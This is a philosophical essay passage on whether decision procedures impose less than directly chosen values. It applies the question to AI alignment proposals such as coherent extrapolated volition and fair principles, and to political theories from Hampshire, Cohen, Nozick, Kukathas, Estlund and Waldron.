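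MacAskill has an answer to part of this worry. Armies and markets test beliefs about weapons and prices, but a country can win a war without having better values than the loser. A ban on irreversible acts also doesn't have to stop growth. The worry is more serious if reflection consists only of discussion, but MacAskill's exploratory society would also include political experiments. His proposed population limits could still weaken one of its sources of evidence. If the most attractive country were full and had to close its borders, migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

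Reflection could also go wrong in less obvious ways. People tend to become more attached to a principle once it seems to fit everything they know. Someone who spends ten years with arguments for individual freedom and then meets the arguments for obedience may try to fit them around freedom, while someone who meets them in the opposite order may do the reverse, even if both are careful and sincere. The wording of an argument and the company people keep while they think about it can also matter. An AI adviser told to be neutral would still have to decide what to mention first and how to put it. Somebody therefore has to make choices about how people reflect before they start, and those choices may affect what they conclude.

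*For A Deep Reflection* defends reflection on the grounds that careful thought usually improves decisions. It argues that anyone who denies this should probably want people to think less than they do now, since people are unlikely to be thinking exactly the right amount already. This is a reasonable case for thinking longer before settling the galaxy, but it doesn't show that people who start with different values would converge, or that the organisers' choices wouldn't matter. *The Long (Self-)Correction* questions whether a shortage of time is the main problem, because humans may have flaws that more thinking won't fix.

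Torges reports that by 2026 some people in the field thought the reflection might take only weeks or months with AI, which might seem to make many of these difficulties less important. He objects that this treats two kinds of reflection as one. The first is learning, in which people's beliefs become more accurate, and AI can speed it up enormously. The second, which he calls becoming, is a change in what a person values and how they decide. Torges thinks people can change in this way only through practice and lived experience, so it takes about as long as a human life allows.

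He imagines that an AI simulates a person's future reflection and reports that, after enough thought, they would give up their desire for revenge. The person still wants revenge now, so the report is at most a reason to reconsider. Different ways of simulating the reflection might also give different answers, and no way of choosing between them has special authority. Moral facts, if they exist, would be of limited help, because a person can learn that something is right and still not care enough to do it.

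Handing the decision to AI would therefore skip most of the reflection. Torges expects that people who had actually reflected for thousands of years would seem alien to us, and might want a world that nobody alive now understands or cares about. If AI created that world now, people would have to live in it with their present values. They could complain that someone had imposed values on them, and learning that they would eventually have reached those values themselves would be little comfort. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would have an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, would require people to accept that kind of justification.

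## Does giving an AI a process instead of values solve the problem?

People who build a very capable AI have to give it something to aim at. If they don't want to impose their own values, they could give it a procedure for finding out which values to act on. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI predict what humanity would want after reflection. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has proposed finding principles for AI that people with different values could endorse.

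### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the choice Fred would make if he knew better, and extends the idea to moral questions. His proposed AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agree and leave options open where they don't.

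The proposal addresses several complaints about imposing values. Slavery once seemed normal, and an AI that predicted people's moral growth might discover which present customs they will come to regret. Yudkowsky also thought programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting values. To explain this last aim, he imagines unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the AI. They can't tell him to obey the Qur'an, because he would refuse. The best they can hope for is that he will base the AI on everyone's volition and not only his own. Yudkowsky thinks they should follow the same advice themselves.

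This argument works only for people who admit that they might be wrong. Yudkowsky's imaginary terrorists accept the plan partly because they expect that enough reflection would lead everyone to Islam, and their rivals presumably expect a different result. A movement that expected to lose would still have a reason to build its own AI first. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that the plan discounts the politics of the period before such an AI exists.

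The plan also offers minorities little protection. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would have to write it and would probably get some of the rights wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off, but not change its plans. He also conceded that leaving decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

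### Who counts, and how?

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers who defer to society still have to make three ethical choices: whose values count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car. Driving faster saves the passengers time but uses more energy and pollutes more, which is worse for almost everyone else.

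Suppose an AI must set the default speed for a town's self-driving taxis. Of the 60 passengers, 40 want fast driving and 20 want slow. Of the 50 residents who never take the taxis, 10 want fast driving and 40 want slow, but 15 of those 40 residents drive fast in their own cars. People who want fast driving care more about the issue, so a measure of how strongly people feel gives each of them 3 points and everyone else 2.

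| Who counts | How the AI learns their views | How it combines them | Fast | Slow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | It asks them | One vote each | 40 | 20 | Fast |
| Passengers and residents | It asks them | One vote each | 50 | 60 | Slow |
| Passengers and residents | It watches how they drive | One vote each | 65 | 45 | Fast |
| Passengers and residents | It asks them | Weighted by strength | 150 | 120 | Fast |

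Counting the residents changes the result from fast to slow, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the designers also count 30 people who aren't born yet but will live with the pollution, and assume they would want slow driving, slow wins by 90 to 50 on a simple vote and by 180 to 150 when weighted. Someone would have to speak for those 30 people, since nobody can ask them.

The designers can't let the AI choose who counts, because it would need to know whose views on that question to consult. The passengers who like fast driving have a reason to leave the residents out, and most residents have a reason to want to be included. Baum compares this to extending the vote to women, which depended on men voting for it.

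Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the starting group can revise the rules. He would begin with every living human and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. He also preferred starting with a collective decision to granting each person's wishes separately, because a collective can decide to leave individuals alone, while separate individuals would have no way to redesign the system. Being able to revise the rules would make the first choice less important if every reasonable starting point led to the same result. Yudkowsky didn't know whether that would happen. He was willing to accept different results as long as they were all good to live in, though someone excluded at the start might be less willing.

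Measuring people's values can be as contentious as deciding whose values to measure. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimates ranged from –6% a year, which makes later outcomes matter more than present ones, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. The differences came largely from the methods researchers used. The choice of method could therefore determine whether an AI that learns from the results makes large sacrifices for later generations or ignores them.

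Combining values requires a way to compare their strength. Yudkowsky suggested that a weak preference held by 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong one held by 10%. For the two to balance, each person in the smaller group would have to count six times as much. Baum points out that some people refuse such trade-offs. One person may think heavy pollution is always wrong, and another that restricting how people drive is always wrong. If the AI gives their convictions a finite strength, it misrepresents them, but if it treats both as infinitely strong, it can't decide between them.

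These choices also give people ways to capture the process. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of Baum's later work, describes how designers could exclude their opponents, ask loaded questions or give some people extra weight while appearing to defer to society. Outsiders could interfere too. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to post obscenities. Baum thinks that giving each person an equal say might have worked better, but somebody at Microsoft would have had to choose that rule.

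### Which kind of reflection?

Coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem as the long reflection, because how people reflect may affect what they conclude. For example, a nun with doubts might leave the convent if she spent ten years studying other religions but renew her vows if she spent them in silent prayer, without making a mistake of fact or logic in either case.

An AI that had to predict a user's considered values could use one standard for everyone, such as what each person would want if they knew everything relevant. But a version of the user who knew that much might be so unlike her that she couldn't understand what it valued, and it isn't clear why she should defer to it. The AI could instead ask her which kind of reflection she trusts. That would respect her present view, but it would rely on the judgement that reflection was supposed to improve, and she may not have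 a settled answer. If the AI tried to predict which kind she would trust after careful thought, it would first have to choose how she did that thinking.

Yudkowsky noticed this circularity. He wrote that an AI can't define wisdom by asking what a wiser person would call wise, so it should first imagine people who know more and think faster, then ask them what wisdom is. This gives the process a starting point, but it also puts knowledge and quick thinking above other qualities, such as obedience or faith, and the parents in *Mozert* would have reason to object to that.

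Baum also doubts that reflection always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar concluded through reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum assumes that Benatar didn't want this before becoming a philosopher, and thinks that careful thought made Benatar's values worse. Benatar would disagree, and neither of them could settle the matter by appealing to what people would want on reflection, because they would first have to choose a kind of reflection.

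The choice between kinds of reflection matters less when every plausible kind gives the same answer. Almost any version of the nun would object to an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, although he soon decided that this rule shouldn't necessarily be part of the initial design. An AI limited in this way could avoid many disasters without choosing between the nun's possible futures, but it could do much less to decide what kind of society people should build.

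### Fair principles

Gabriel asks which principles would be fair to people who disagree about morality, without trying to predict what people would want or establish which moral beliefs are true. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", leave too much open when an AI's actions affect several people. For example, if a landlord wants a letter that will persuade a tenant to leave, helping the landlord may harm the tenant. They also think the usual arguments for these goals are of the wrong kind, because they don't justify the AI's actions to the people they affect.

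Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. Developers could look for an overlapping consensus, for example on human rights. They could ask what people would choose in Rawls's original position, or they could combine people's actual views through something like a vote. The objections to Rawls's versions of the first two also apply here, and the result of a vote can depend on the voting rule. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest using impartial deliberation to identify the principles, which raises the question of what counts as impartial.

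Fair principles still have an advantage over extrapolated volition, because the people who live under them can read them, argue about them and ask for changes. Someone who disagrees with an AI's prediction of their own volition has much less to argue with. Gabriel's approach is therefore a better answer to the complaint about disrespect, though it may be a worse answer to the complaint about error, because principles people can agree on now may contain mistakes they all share.

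### What agreement on a process leaves out

Suppose everyone in a city agrees, through a fair process, that an AI should send police wherever they will prevent the most crime. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that such agreement would leave other sources of misalignment in place. Developers can't measure all crime, so they may train the AI on arrests, which partly reflect where police already patrol. If two districts have the same amount of crime but police patrol one twice as heavily and make twice as many arrests there, the AI may keep sending it twice as many patrols, even though its residents agreed only to the goal of preventing the most crime.

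They may also not be able to discover the problem, because the developers and the police know far more about the system than they do. LaCroix argues that such differences in knowledge and power also give some people more influence over how an AI is designed and used, even under a procedure that everyone accepts. A fair process can reduce conflict over who has authority, but people still need audits, ways to complain and the power to correct the system. This is a good objection to relying on a fair process alone, but not a reason to prefer values chosen by the developers, since their AI could learn from the same misleading arrests.

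People may also have to express their concerns in categories that don't fit. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this "ontological flattening" when a system treats such categories as neutral and the people affected have no real way to challenge them. One of Mushkani's cases is a two-year project with 30 community organizations to train an AI that generates images of public spaces. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority voting to turn them into preferences the AI could learn.

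Evaluators favoured the retrained AI more often than the original, but many of their comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that the two images were equally good, or that neither showed what mattered. A woman who feels safe in a square because the shopkeepers know her can't express that by choosing between two pictures of it, and asking more people to compare the pictures wouldn't help her.

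The participants helped choose the six criteria, so the developers didn't simply impose them. Mushkani accepts that AI systems need to simplify, but wants the people affected to be able to challenge the categories and have them revised. He also wants developers to report disagreement and neutral answers. The evidence comes from three of Mushkani's own projects, all about urban spaces, and nobody has yet shown that the proposed audits lead to better decisions. The audits would also take time from the community groups they are supposed to help.

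### Approximating political neutrality

Fisher and colleagues accept that no AI can be completely neutral about politics. They propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality, some for individual answers and others for whole systems or the range of AI systems available. For example, a model can refuse to answer a political question or present several reasonable views. Society can also have many models with different leanings, so that no single one has too much influence.

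Each of these techniques has a drawback. A model that refuses to discuss whether an election was fraudulent treats both parties alike, but it withholds evidence that could show one of them is wrong. Presenting several reasonable views is more informative, and Stray and colleagues found that opponents can approve of the same two-sided answer, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. With many models to choose from, people may pick whichever one agrees with them. Fisher and colleagues also assessed the answers of existing language models, showing how developers could check for some of these techniques, but developers would still have to decide which technique to use when two conflict.

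### A government order to be neutral

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts AI. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these standards into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

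Supporters argue that taxpayers shouldn't fund AI that hides facts to promote a political cause. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. It applies only to what the government buys, and it lets developers show compliance by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give a model.

Critics reply that an order that singles out one side's ideas isn't neutral. They also worry that companies will change their models for everyone to keep government customers, and that a vague standard will lead companies to avoid whatever officials dislike. Someone can share the supporters' objection to inaccurate pictures of popes and still have these worries. If a later president signed the same order but named Christian nationalism as the distorting ideology, many of the current order's supporters would probably doubt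 that it was neutral.

The two sides are partly applying different tests. The order's test concerns what developers intend, while its critics look at what the government intends and how its rule treats different views. They also disagree about what is fact and what is ideology. Suppose a user asks why Black Americans earn less than white Americans on average. One person may think an answer that mentions present-day discrimination promotes DEI, while another may think an answer that omits it hides a fact.

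Disclosing a model's instructions is easier to defend, because people on both sides can want to see them. But if an agency finds an instruction telling the model to mention discrimination, it still has to decide whether that instruction makes the model more accurate or less neutral.

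## If no procedure is neutral, is a procedure still less of an imposition?

Someone can accept that no procedure is neutral and still prefer procedures to outcomes. A procedure may rest on fewer values than an established church does, more people may share those values, or later generations may find the procedure easier to undo. These advantages don't always go together. For example, a rule that a third of the country detests may be easier to repeal than one that nearly everyone accepts. A claim that one arrangement imposes less than another therefore needs a measure, as does a claim about degrees of neutrality.

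### Hearing the other side

Hampshire, whom Cohen criticized, looked for the procedure that most people already share. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1996), he argues that almost every society has somewhere for people to argue both sides of a dispute before anyone decides it, such as courts that settle rival claims, councils that debate war and peace, and inquiries into who was to blame for a disaster. They all follow the same rule, to hear the other side. He thinks a procedure that breaks this rule is unjust everywhere, whatever people believe about the good.

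Beyond that, he asks only that a society have an institution in which the argument can take place. Its detailed rules are accidents of history, and people may fight over those too. Even a duel, unlike an ambush, can be fair, because both sides have the same chance under known rules. A 2000 review in The New York Review of Books observes that many Enlightenment liberals fought to abolish duelling under any circumstances. They evidently thought that a fair procedure could still be a bad way to settle a quarrel.

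Hampshire offers people who don't value fairness a reason to accept his rule. He argues that everyone decides what to do by weighing considerations for and against, a habit he thinks children learn by watching adults argue. A fanatic therefore already uses in private the method he refuses to use in public. In *Conflict or Avoiding Evil*, Abramovich (2019) emphasizes a different argument in Hampshire's work. Without rules for conflict, the people most determined to dominate tend to win, and nearly every morality condemns the killing and oppression that follow. As a British intelligence officer, Hampshire had questioned people who did such things, including the SS leader Ernst Kaltenbrunner. Abramovich thinks this argument avoids the usual objection to Rawls because it doesn't depend on the value of autonomy.

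The argument from private reasoning is weak, because a general planning a massacre can weigh every consideration for and against it without consulting the victims. The New York Review of Books explains that, for Hampshire, even dictators have to listen to their generals, but the generals are not the other side. Nearly all societies hear some people before deciding, but they disagree about whom to hear. Mill's Calvinist might welcome argument among the faithful but consider it a sin to give heretics a platform.

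The argument from evil is better, since the Calvinist has as much reason as anyone to fear a civil war. But that fear gives him a reason to hear his opponents only while they are strong enough to fight. The reviewer asks what to do about people "for whom fairness has lost its loveliness", and Hampshire's book offers little in answer except a warning that violence will follow.

Hampshire also thinks people may override fair procedure to preserve life or prevent widespread misery, and he would obstruct a majority himself if its policy were overwhelmingly evil. Many opponents of abortion believe they face this situation. People who accept the same exceptions can therefore disagree about whether one applies to a dispute, for the same reasons that they disagree about the dispute itself.

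### Is a thinner procedure always less of an imposition?

Cohen suggests that people have reason to care about being heard because their convictions give them strong reasons to speak about public affairs, and because equal political standing supports their sense of their own worth. But these interests extend beyond politics. A woman's faith may oblige her both to speak against a war and to worship on Saturday. If her convictions are a good reason to let her address the public, they are also a reason to let her keep the Sabbath.

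Cohen concludes that moral disagreement never separates procedure neatly from substance. He compares it to a dispute among mathematicians about what counts as a proof. As the dispute grows, they may agree on fewer theorems, but they won't end up agreeing on the theorems about even numbers while disagreeing on all those about odd numbers.

In the Sunday worship example, Cohen stipulates that everyone considers the procedure fair. He notes that without this stipulation, the minority might say that "a fair procedure is a procedure that yields fair outcomes" and that this one is plainly unfair. That complaint would be ordinary, since people often judge electoral districts and supermajority rules by how well they protect important interests.

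A vote also can't always settle whether the conditions for a fair vote are in place. An essay in Boston Review on Habermas and Dworkin gives the example of a law against racist speech, which some people think political equality requires and others think would violate political equality. If only a properly democratic debate can make a law legitimate, citizens need to know whether to permit racist speech before they can hold the debate that is supposed to decide that question.

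None of this shows that procedures impose as much as outcomes do. Cohen accepts that as people's moral disagreements grow, they will agree on less and will no longer share some substantive ideas. A country's citizens might agree on free worship and still reject Rawls's difference principle. But Cohen undermines the assumption that taking substance out of a constitution always makes it less of an imposition. Suppose one constitution guarantees only votes and free political speech, and another also guarantees free worship. The first contains fewer values, but a small sect has much more to fear from it. The second takes from the majority only the power to control how other people worship.

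### Leaving instead of agreeing

People who can leave a community don't have to agree with its members about how to live, or even about how to make decisions. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state that protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. Within it, people could found whatever communities they liked. A commune could forbid private property and a monastery could require silence, as long as nobody had to join or stay. Reason's review of the book, also titled *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, describes the minimal state as the framework that aspiring utopian communities would choose.

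Chandran Kukathas asks for even less in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He imagines a society of many communities that tolerate one another without a supreme authority over them. Schliesser used Kukathas's idea that people's basic interest is in not having to act against conscience, and Kukathas relies on the freedom to leave to protect that interest. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021) explains that Kymlicka would not tolerate a community that denied girls an education, because he derives toleration from autonomy, whereas Kukathas would leave it alone, because he treats toleration as a first principle.

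Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, a village wife and mother who has never wanted to live anywhere else. He considers her free even if she doesn't know that she could leave, because she hasn't rejected her life. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat (2021) imagine Meliha, who thinks her community's treatment of women is outrageous and stays only because she has never heard of an alternative. Nobody coerces her, but she lives in a way that her conscience rejects. This is a serious problem for Kukathas, who wanted to protect her conscience.

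Information alone might not help Meliha, because she might not survive the journey and has none of the skills she would need if she did. Kukathas accepts that leaving can be very costly, but replies that "the magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom" (quoted in the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*). For instance, an employer who raises a worker's pay makes quitting more costly but has done nothing wrong. Baccarini and Perhat answer that all of Meliha's alternatives are miserable because of her community's own practices.

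Nozick thought a choice between bad options is still voluntary if the people who limited those options had a right to act as they did. In his example, 26 women and 26 men all agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thought the last two still marry voluntarily, because the others had a right to marry whom they chose. By this test, Meliha stays voluntarily if the people who left her unprepared were within their rights. So to decide whether she is free to leave, we first have to decide what a community owes its daughters, which is one of the things communities disagree about most.

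The harder problem is children, who never chose to join and can't leave. Nozick wrote that they must be "informed of the range of alternatives in the world". But according to *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, he left open how to ensure this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports that he never developed the book's views further. Any serious attempt to inform every child would impose on parents like those in *Mozert*. Kukathas avoids this imposition, but he admits that his position leaves children "at the mercy of their groups", even groups that practise genital mutilation.

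The philosopher Michael Otsuka defends a more egalitarian archipelago, in which even a theocracy must educate its children well enough to choose another society and prosper there. In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, Ben-Porath (2010) would design the right to leave mainly for adults and add "entrance paths" into the wider society. A government might offer schooling and housing to a woman who leaves at 25. That would interfere less with how parents raise their children but would come too late for a girl whose community had already mutilated her.

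Someone also has to enforce the right to leave. If a village blocks the only road out, Kukathas's archipelago has no single authority to clear it. Otsuka's communities have to prepare their children to leave, which threatens the communities' survival. Baccarini and Perhat point out that leaders who refuse may be acting on their own consciences. A central state strong enough to overrule them would be hard to distinguish from the liberal state the archipelago was supposed to replace. Nozick's minimal state would need some of the same powers, and anyone who captured it would control exit from every community.

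Baccarini and Perhat also ask why conscience should count only within a community's borders. Some people believe they have a duty to suppress sin everywhere. Kukathas would make them tolerate their neighbours, so his framework imposes toleration on them.

Even a right to leave that worked perfectly might not be enough. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) notes that many liberal egalitarians would call a theocracy with an Inquisition illegitimate even if its subjects could leave, a view that Otsuka challenges. Someone who objects only to imposing values has reason to agree with Otsuka about adults who joined knowingly and can still leave. But few people belong to their communities in that way. Kukathas recognizes in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013) that what a right to leave amounts to depends on the group, the surrounding society, and the person's status.

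### Why not flip a coin?

People who can't leave a group have to make some decisions together, and they often defend voting because it is fair. But according to Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, nothing is fairer between two options than a coin flip, and few people would feel much obligation to obey a law chosen that way. Adding discussion doesn't solve this. A town could debate an issue thoroughly and then pick at random from the options that anyone still supported, so that no view suffered for being unpopular. Anyone who would still prefer a vote must value something besides fairness.

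Estlund thinks the missing value is a tendency to reach good decisions. On his account, a law is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that is better than chance, and better than the available alternatives, at finding the right answer. A mistaken law can therefore still be legitimate. The case for the procedure must also be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. He does not conclude that experts should rule, because reasonable citizens may refuse to surrender their moral judgement to anybody.

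This makes a vote more like Rawls's criminal trial than his lottery. But it is hard to show that voters do better than chance when they choose values. Investigators sometimes discover that a jury convicted the wrong person, but no discovery is likely to satisfy everyone about whether God requires worship on Sunday. Estlund's appeal to reasonable citizens also brings back the dispute over who counts as reasonable.

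The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends voting without claiming that it finds the right answer. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he starts from societies whose members need to act together but disagree about what to do, including about what justice requires. They can't pick a procedure by checking which one produces just results, because they disagree about which results are just. Majority decision gives each person's view the greatest weight it can have while giving everyone else's the same weight. Unlike a coin toss, it lets people's views affect the outcome, since one person's change of mind can decide a close vote.

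Waldron also doubts that courts can avoid disagreement. Judges disagree about rights too and settle the matter by voting, so giving them the final say means counting far fewer people's opinions. In a 2006 essay, he limited this argument to societies whose democratic institutions work reasonably well and where most people take rights seriously.

But people disagree about procedures as well as about justice, so disagreement alone can't show that majorities should decide. Waldron also relies on the idea that a law-making procedure should give equal respect to everyone's judgement. Mill's Calvinist rejects this, because he doesn't think God's law should depend on how many people agree with it.

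### People who always lose

Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake. In a vote on prison conditions, for example, many people who side with the prisoners have never been to prison. He thinks the phrase "tyranny of the majority" is most accurate when the people outvoted are also those whose rights the majority has got wrong. He accepts that his case is weaker where prejudice isolates a minority.

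The town with two faiths could easily become such a place. Suppose it chooses each year which faith's holy day will be a public holiday, and that its 900 members of faith A and 100 members of faith B always prefer their own. The town could let the majority decide, flip a coin, or let one randomly chosen resident decide, a method that Estlund calls "Queen for a Day". Over 20 years, these rules would produce the following results on average:

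| Rule | Years A wins | Years B wins | Residents who get their choice in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 20 | 0 | 90% |
| A random resident decides | 18 | 2 | 82% |
| Coin flip | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Each rule treats all residents alike on any one occasion. Majority voting satisfies the most people every year but gives B's members nothing in 20 years. Letting a randomly chosen resident decide each year would give B two holidays on average, with about a 12% chance of none. The town could guarantee B two holidays by having groups take turns in proportion to their size, but then it would have to decide which groups are entitled to a turn.

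A majority vote is easier to defend when majorities change. Suppose another town has three groups of equal size, and on every issue two of them outvote the third. If the alliances shift evenly, each group wins two votes out of three, but if the same two groups always vote together, the third never wins. The rule is the same in both cases, and two thirds of the residents get their way each time, so someone who studied only the rule or average satisfaction would not notice the difference.

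Hampshire thought that the value of democracy lies in defending minorities, and that justice requires a proper hearing for them. Faith B could get a proper hearing every year and still lose each time. The town could help by letting B's members take their own holy day off work, which would leave less for the vote to decide. Cohen similarly thinks constitutions attract more agreement when they lower the stakes of political battles. Both approaches settle part of the outcome before people vote.

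### Procedure and outcome on the four complaints

A procedure can produce more errors than a direct choice of values. Suppose some founders have a 70% chance of choosing the right values and can fix them for ten generations, while each generation choosing for itself would have a 60% chance of being right. On average, seven generations would have the right values under the founders' plan, compared with six if each generation chose for itself. But the founders' plan also carries a 30% chance that all ten generations go wrong. If each generation chose independently, that chance would be about one in 10,000.

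Being able to reverse decisions therefore protects against the worst case, but people do better on average only if they also learn. If their chance of being right starts at 60% and rises by three percentage points each generation, they can expect about 7.4 good generations, slightly more than under the founders. A right to leave can slow this learning. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that the people who care most about an organization's failings may be the first to leave, and the organization then loses their criticism.

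A procedure that isn't neutral may still be more respectful than imposing values directly. A ruler who imposes the right values gives no weight to anyone else's judgement, whereas a vote gives some weight even to the judgement of the losers. This is true whatever the result, but only for people who can vote, which excludes children and people not yet born. Even among voters, a permanent minority's votes may never change the result. Imposing an outcome can also be more respectful than using a fair procedure. For example, a decree that permanently guaranteed free worship would treat a small sect with more respect than a fair annual vote on whether to let its members worship.

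A fair procedure has a smaller advantage when it comes to reducing resistance. In the Swedish experiments, people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they got the outcome they wanted than on the procedure. An unpopular law that passes in a fair vote may provoke almost as much resistance as an unpopular decree, and a popular decree may provoke hardly any. Losers have more reason to comply if they expect to win another time or can leave. A small minority with neither prospect may still not resist because it is too weak, but that wouldn't make its treatment more respectful.

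Procedures help most with conflict, provided that losing isn't disastrous. In the earlier example of two powers racing to lock in their own values, winning was worth 100 to each, losing 0 and a race 40. A winner-take-all vote would be worth 50 to a power with an even chance of winning, so that power would prefer the vote to the race. With only a 30% chance, the vote would be worth 30 and the power would rather race. If the two sides first agree on protections for the loser, so that winning is worth 80 and losing 50, the vote is worth 59 even to the weaker power, which then no longer has a reason to race.

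The weaker power would also have to believe that the winner would respect those protections. Hampshire thought institutions earn respect mainly through customary use and growing familiarity, and he hoped disarmament talks would gradually develop a kind of case law this way. Rivals settling the world's values by a newly designed vote would have no such history to rely on.
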